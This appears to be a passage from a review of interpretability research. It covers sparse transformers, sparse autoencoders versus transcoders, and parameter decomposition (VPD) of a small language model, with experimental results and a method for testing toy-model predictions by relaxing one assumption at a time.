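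The neurons were also easier to interpret than those in ordinary transformers. A language model described each sampled neuron and then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 67% for neurons in one with the same width. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat".

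Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained share of the layer's output | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Average cosine similarity to the true output vectors | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The same number of random directions in 256 dimensions would give a best match with a similarity of about 0.24, so both methods found real structure. But a similarity of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45°. The sparse autoencoder did poorly even though the exact answer was available to it. Researchers had already seen this failure on planted features, and here it also occurred on natural text. The transcoder kept its advantage when the researchers changed its sparsity or type, so the advantage didn't depend on copying the layer's exact form.

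Another experiment used the sparse layer as the teacher for an ordinary student layer with 1,024 neurons. The student left 7.8% of the variance unexplained. The researchers measured how active each student neuron was, on average, when a given teacher neuron was active. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of this activity, while about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each student neuron. One student neuron combined teacher neurons for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The student's weight vectors also resembled weighted averages of the corresponding teacher vectors, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

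This is much closer to superposition in a real network than a toy model with hand-picked features. However, the measure is based on joint activity, so it doesn't show that each associated teacher neuron contributes to what the student neuron does. The known units also cover only the MLP layers, and nobody specified what the attention layers compute. Finally, children's stories require little abstract reasoning.

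Larger versions may be practical. Across 35 models, the researchers fitted the loss with the formula $1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$, where $M$ is the MLP's width relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. It is unknown whether this holds for models far outside the tested range.

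### Parameter decomposition on a language model

Parameter decomposition has also moved from toy networks to language models, in about a year. APD and SPD recovered known components in toy networks, and researchers then used SPD to find induction heads in a small transformer and to decompose a single layer of GPT-2 small. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a language model except its embeddings. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on a broad collection of text.

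SPD tests supposedly unimportant components only by changing them at random. The new method, VPD, also searches for the combination of changes that does the most damage. Even without a realistic network, an imaginary decomposition shows why the combinations matter. It has one component for each training example, which produces the right output for that example alone, and it treats all the other components as unimportant for that example. Removing the others leaves the output perfect, even though the components form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. Leaving some of the others on spoils the output and shows that the decomposition is wrong.

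VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever used. On average, about 205 were important at each position in the text. The table compares the resulting losses. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
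| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how much the sparse versions leave out, even though the losses look close. Late in training, a model needs a lot of compute for a small improvement.

As in the toy networks, the number of pieces VPD used hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available eightfold, whereas transcoder latents kept splitting. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. VPD also lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders for the same objective.

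In the decomposition, a single pair of pieces accounted for much of the attention to recent words across several attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. Removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

The results were worse in the adversarial test, which searched for damaging changes. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, by which point the two outputs had almost nothing in common. One circuit of 14 pieces correctly completed "< u , v" with a closing bracket when the researchers removed everything else, but it failed completely under adversarial changes. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can exploit faint noise in circuits that the model isn't really using, but they don't know how much robustness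 is enough.

They also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that was active at the start of emoticons and redirected its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with less disruption elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this example because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

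In toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues could compare SPD's pieces with components they already knew. The method transferred to a language model, but there they had no known components for comparison and had to rely on reconstruction, sparsity, robustness and readable descriptions. An incorrect decomposition could do well on some of these measures, as the 14-piece circuit did until the adversarial test.

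### Relaxing one assumption at a time

If a prediction from a toy network is tested directly in a language model, a failure is hard to diagnose because so many things have changed at once. It is more informative to derive the prediction in the solvable model, write down what would count as a failure, change one assumption and test the prediction again. The prediction has to concern something measurable in both settings, such as loss or learning rate. A student's overlap with teacher neurons can't be measured when there is no teacher network.

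Several experiments described earlier already fit this pattern, at least roughly.

| Prediction | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Students specialise after a plateau | Inputs built from hidden variables | Survived |
| Students pass through a plateau | Natural gradient descent | No plateau at low learning rates |
| Finding the direction in $z^3 - 3z$ takes about $N^2$ examples | Reused batch | About $N$ examples were enough |
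| Narrow students copy as many teacher neurons as they can | A trained Gemma layer as teacher | Far fewer copies |

Each of the first three rows shows whether one assumption matters. The last row is harder to interpret because Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment changed the inputs, the type of neuron and the overlaps among the teacher's neurons at once. Any of these changes could explain the missing copies.

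One could separate them by going back to the artificial teacher and making only its inputs sparse, then only its weight vectors correlated. If neither change reduced the copying, one would then try both together, because assumptions can matter in combination. The sparse transformers are an intermediate case. Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 models, with copies saved at every tenth of training, so researchers could train narrow students on teachers of different sparsity while keeping the text the same.
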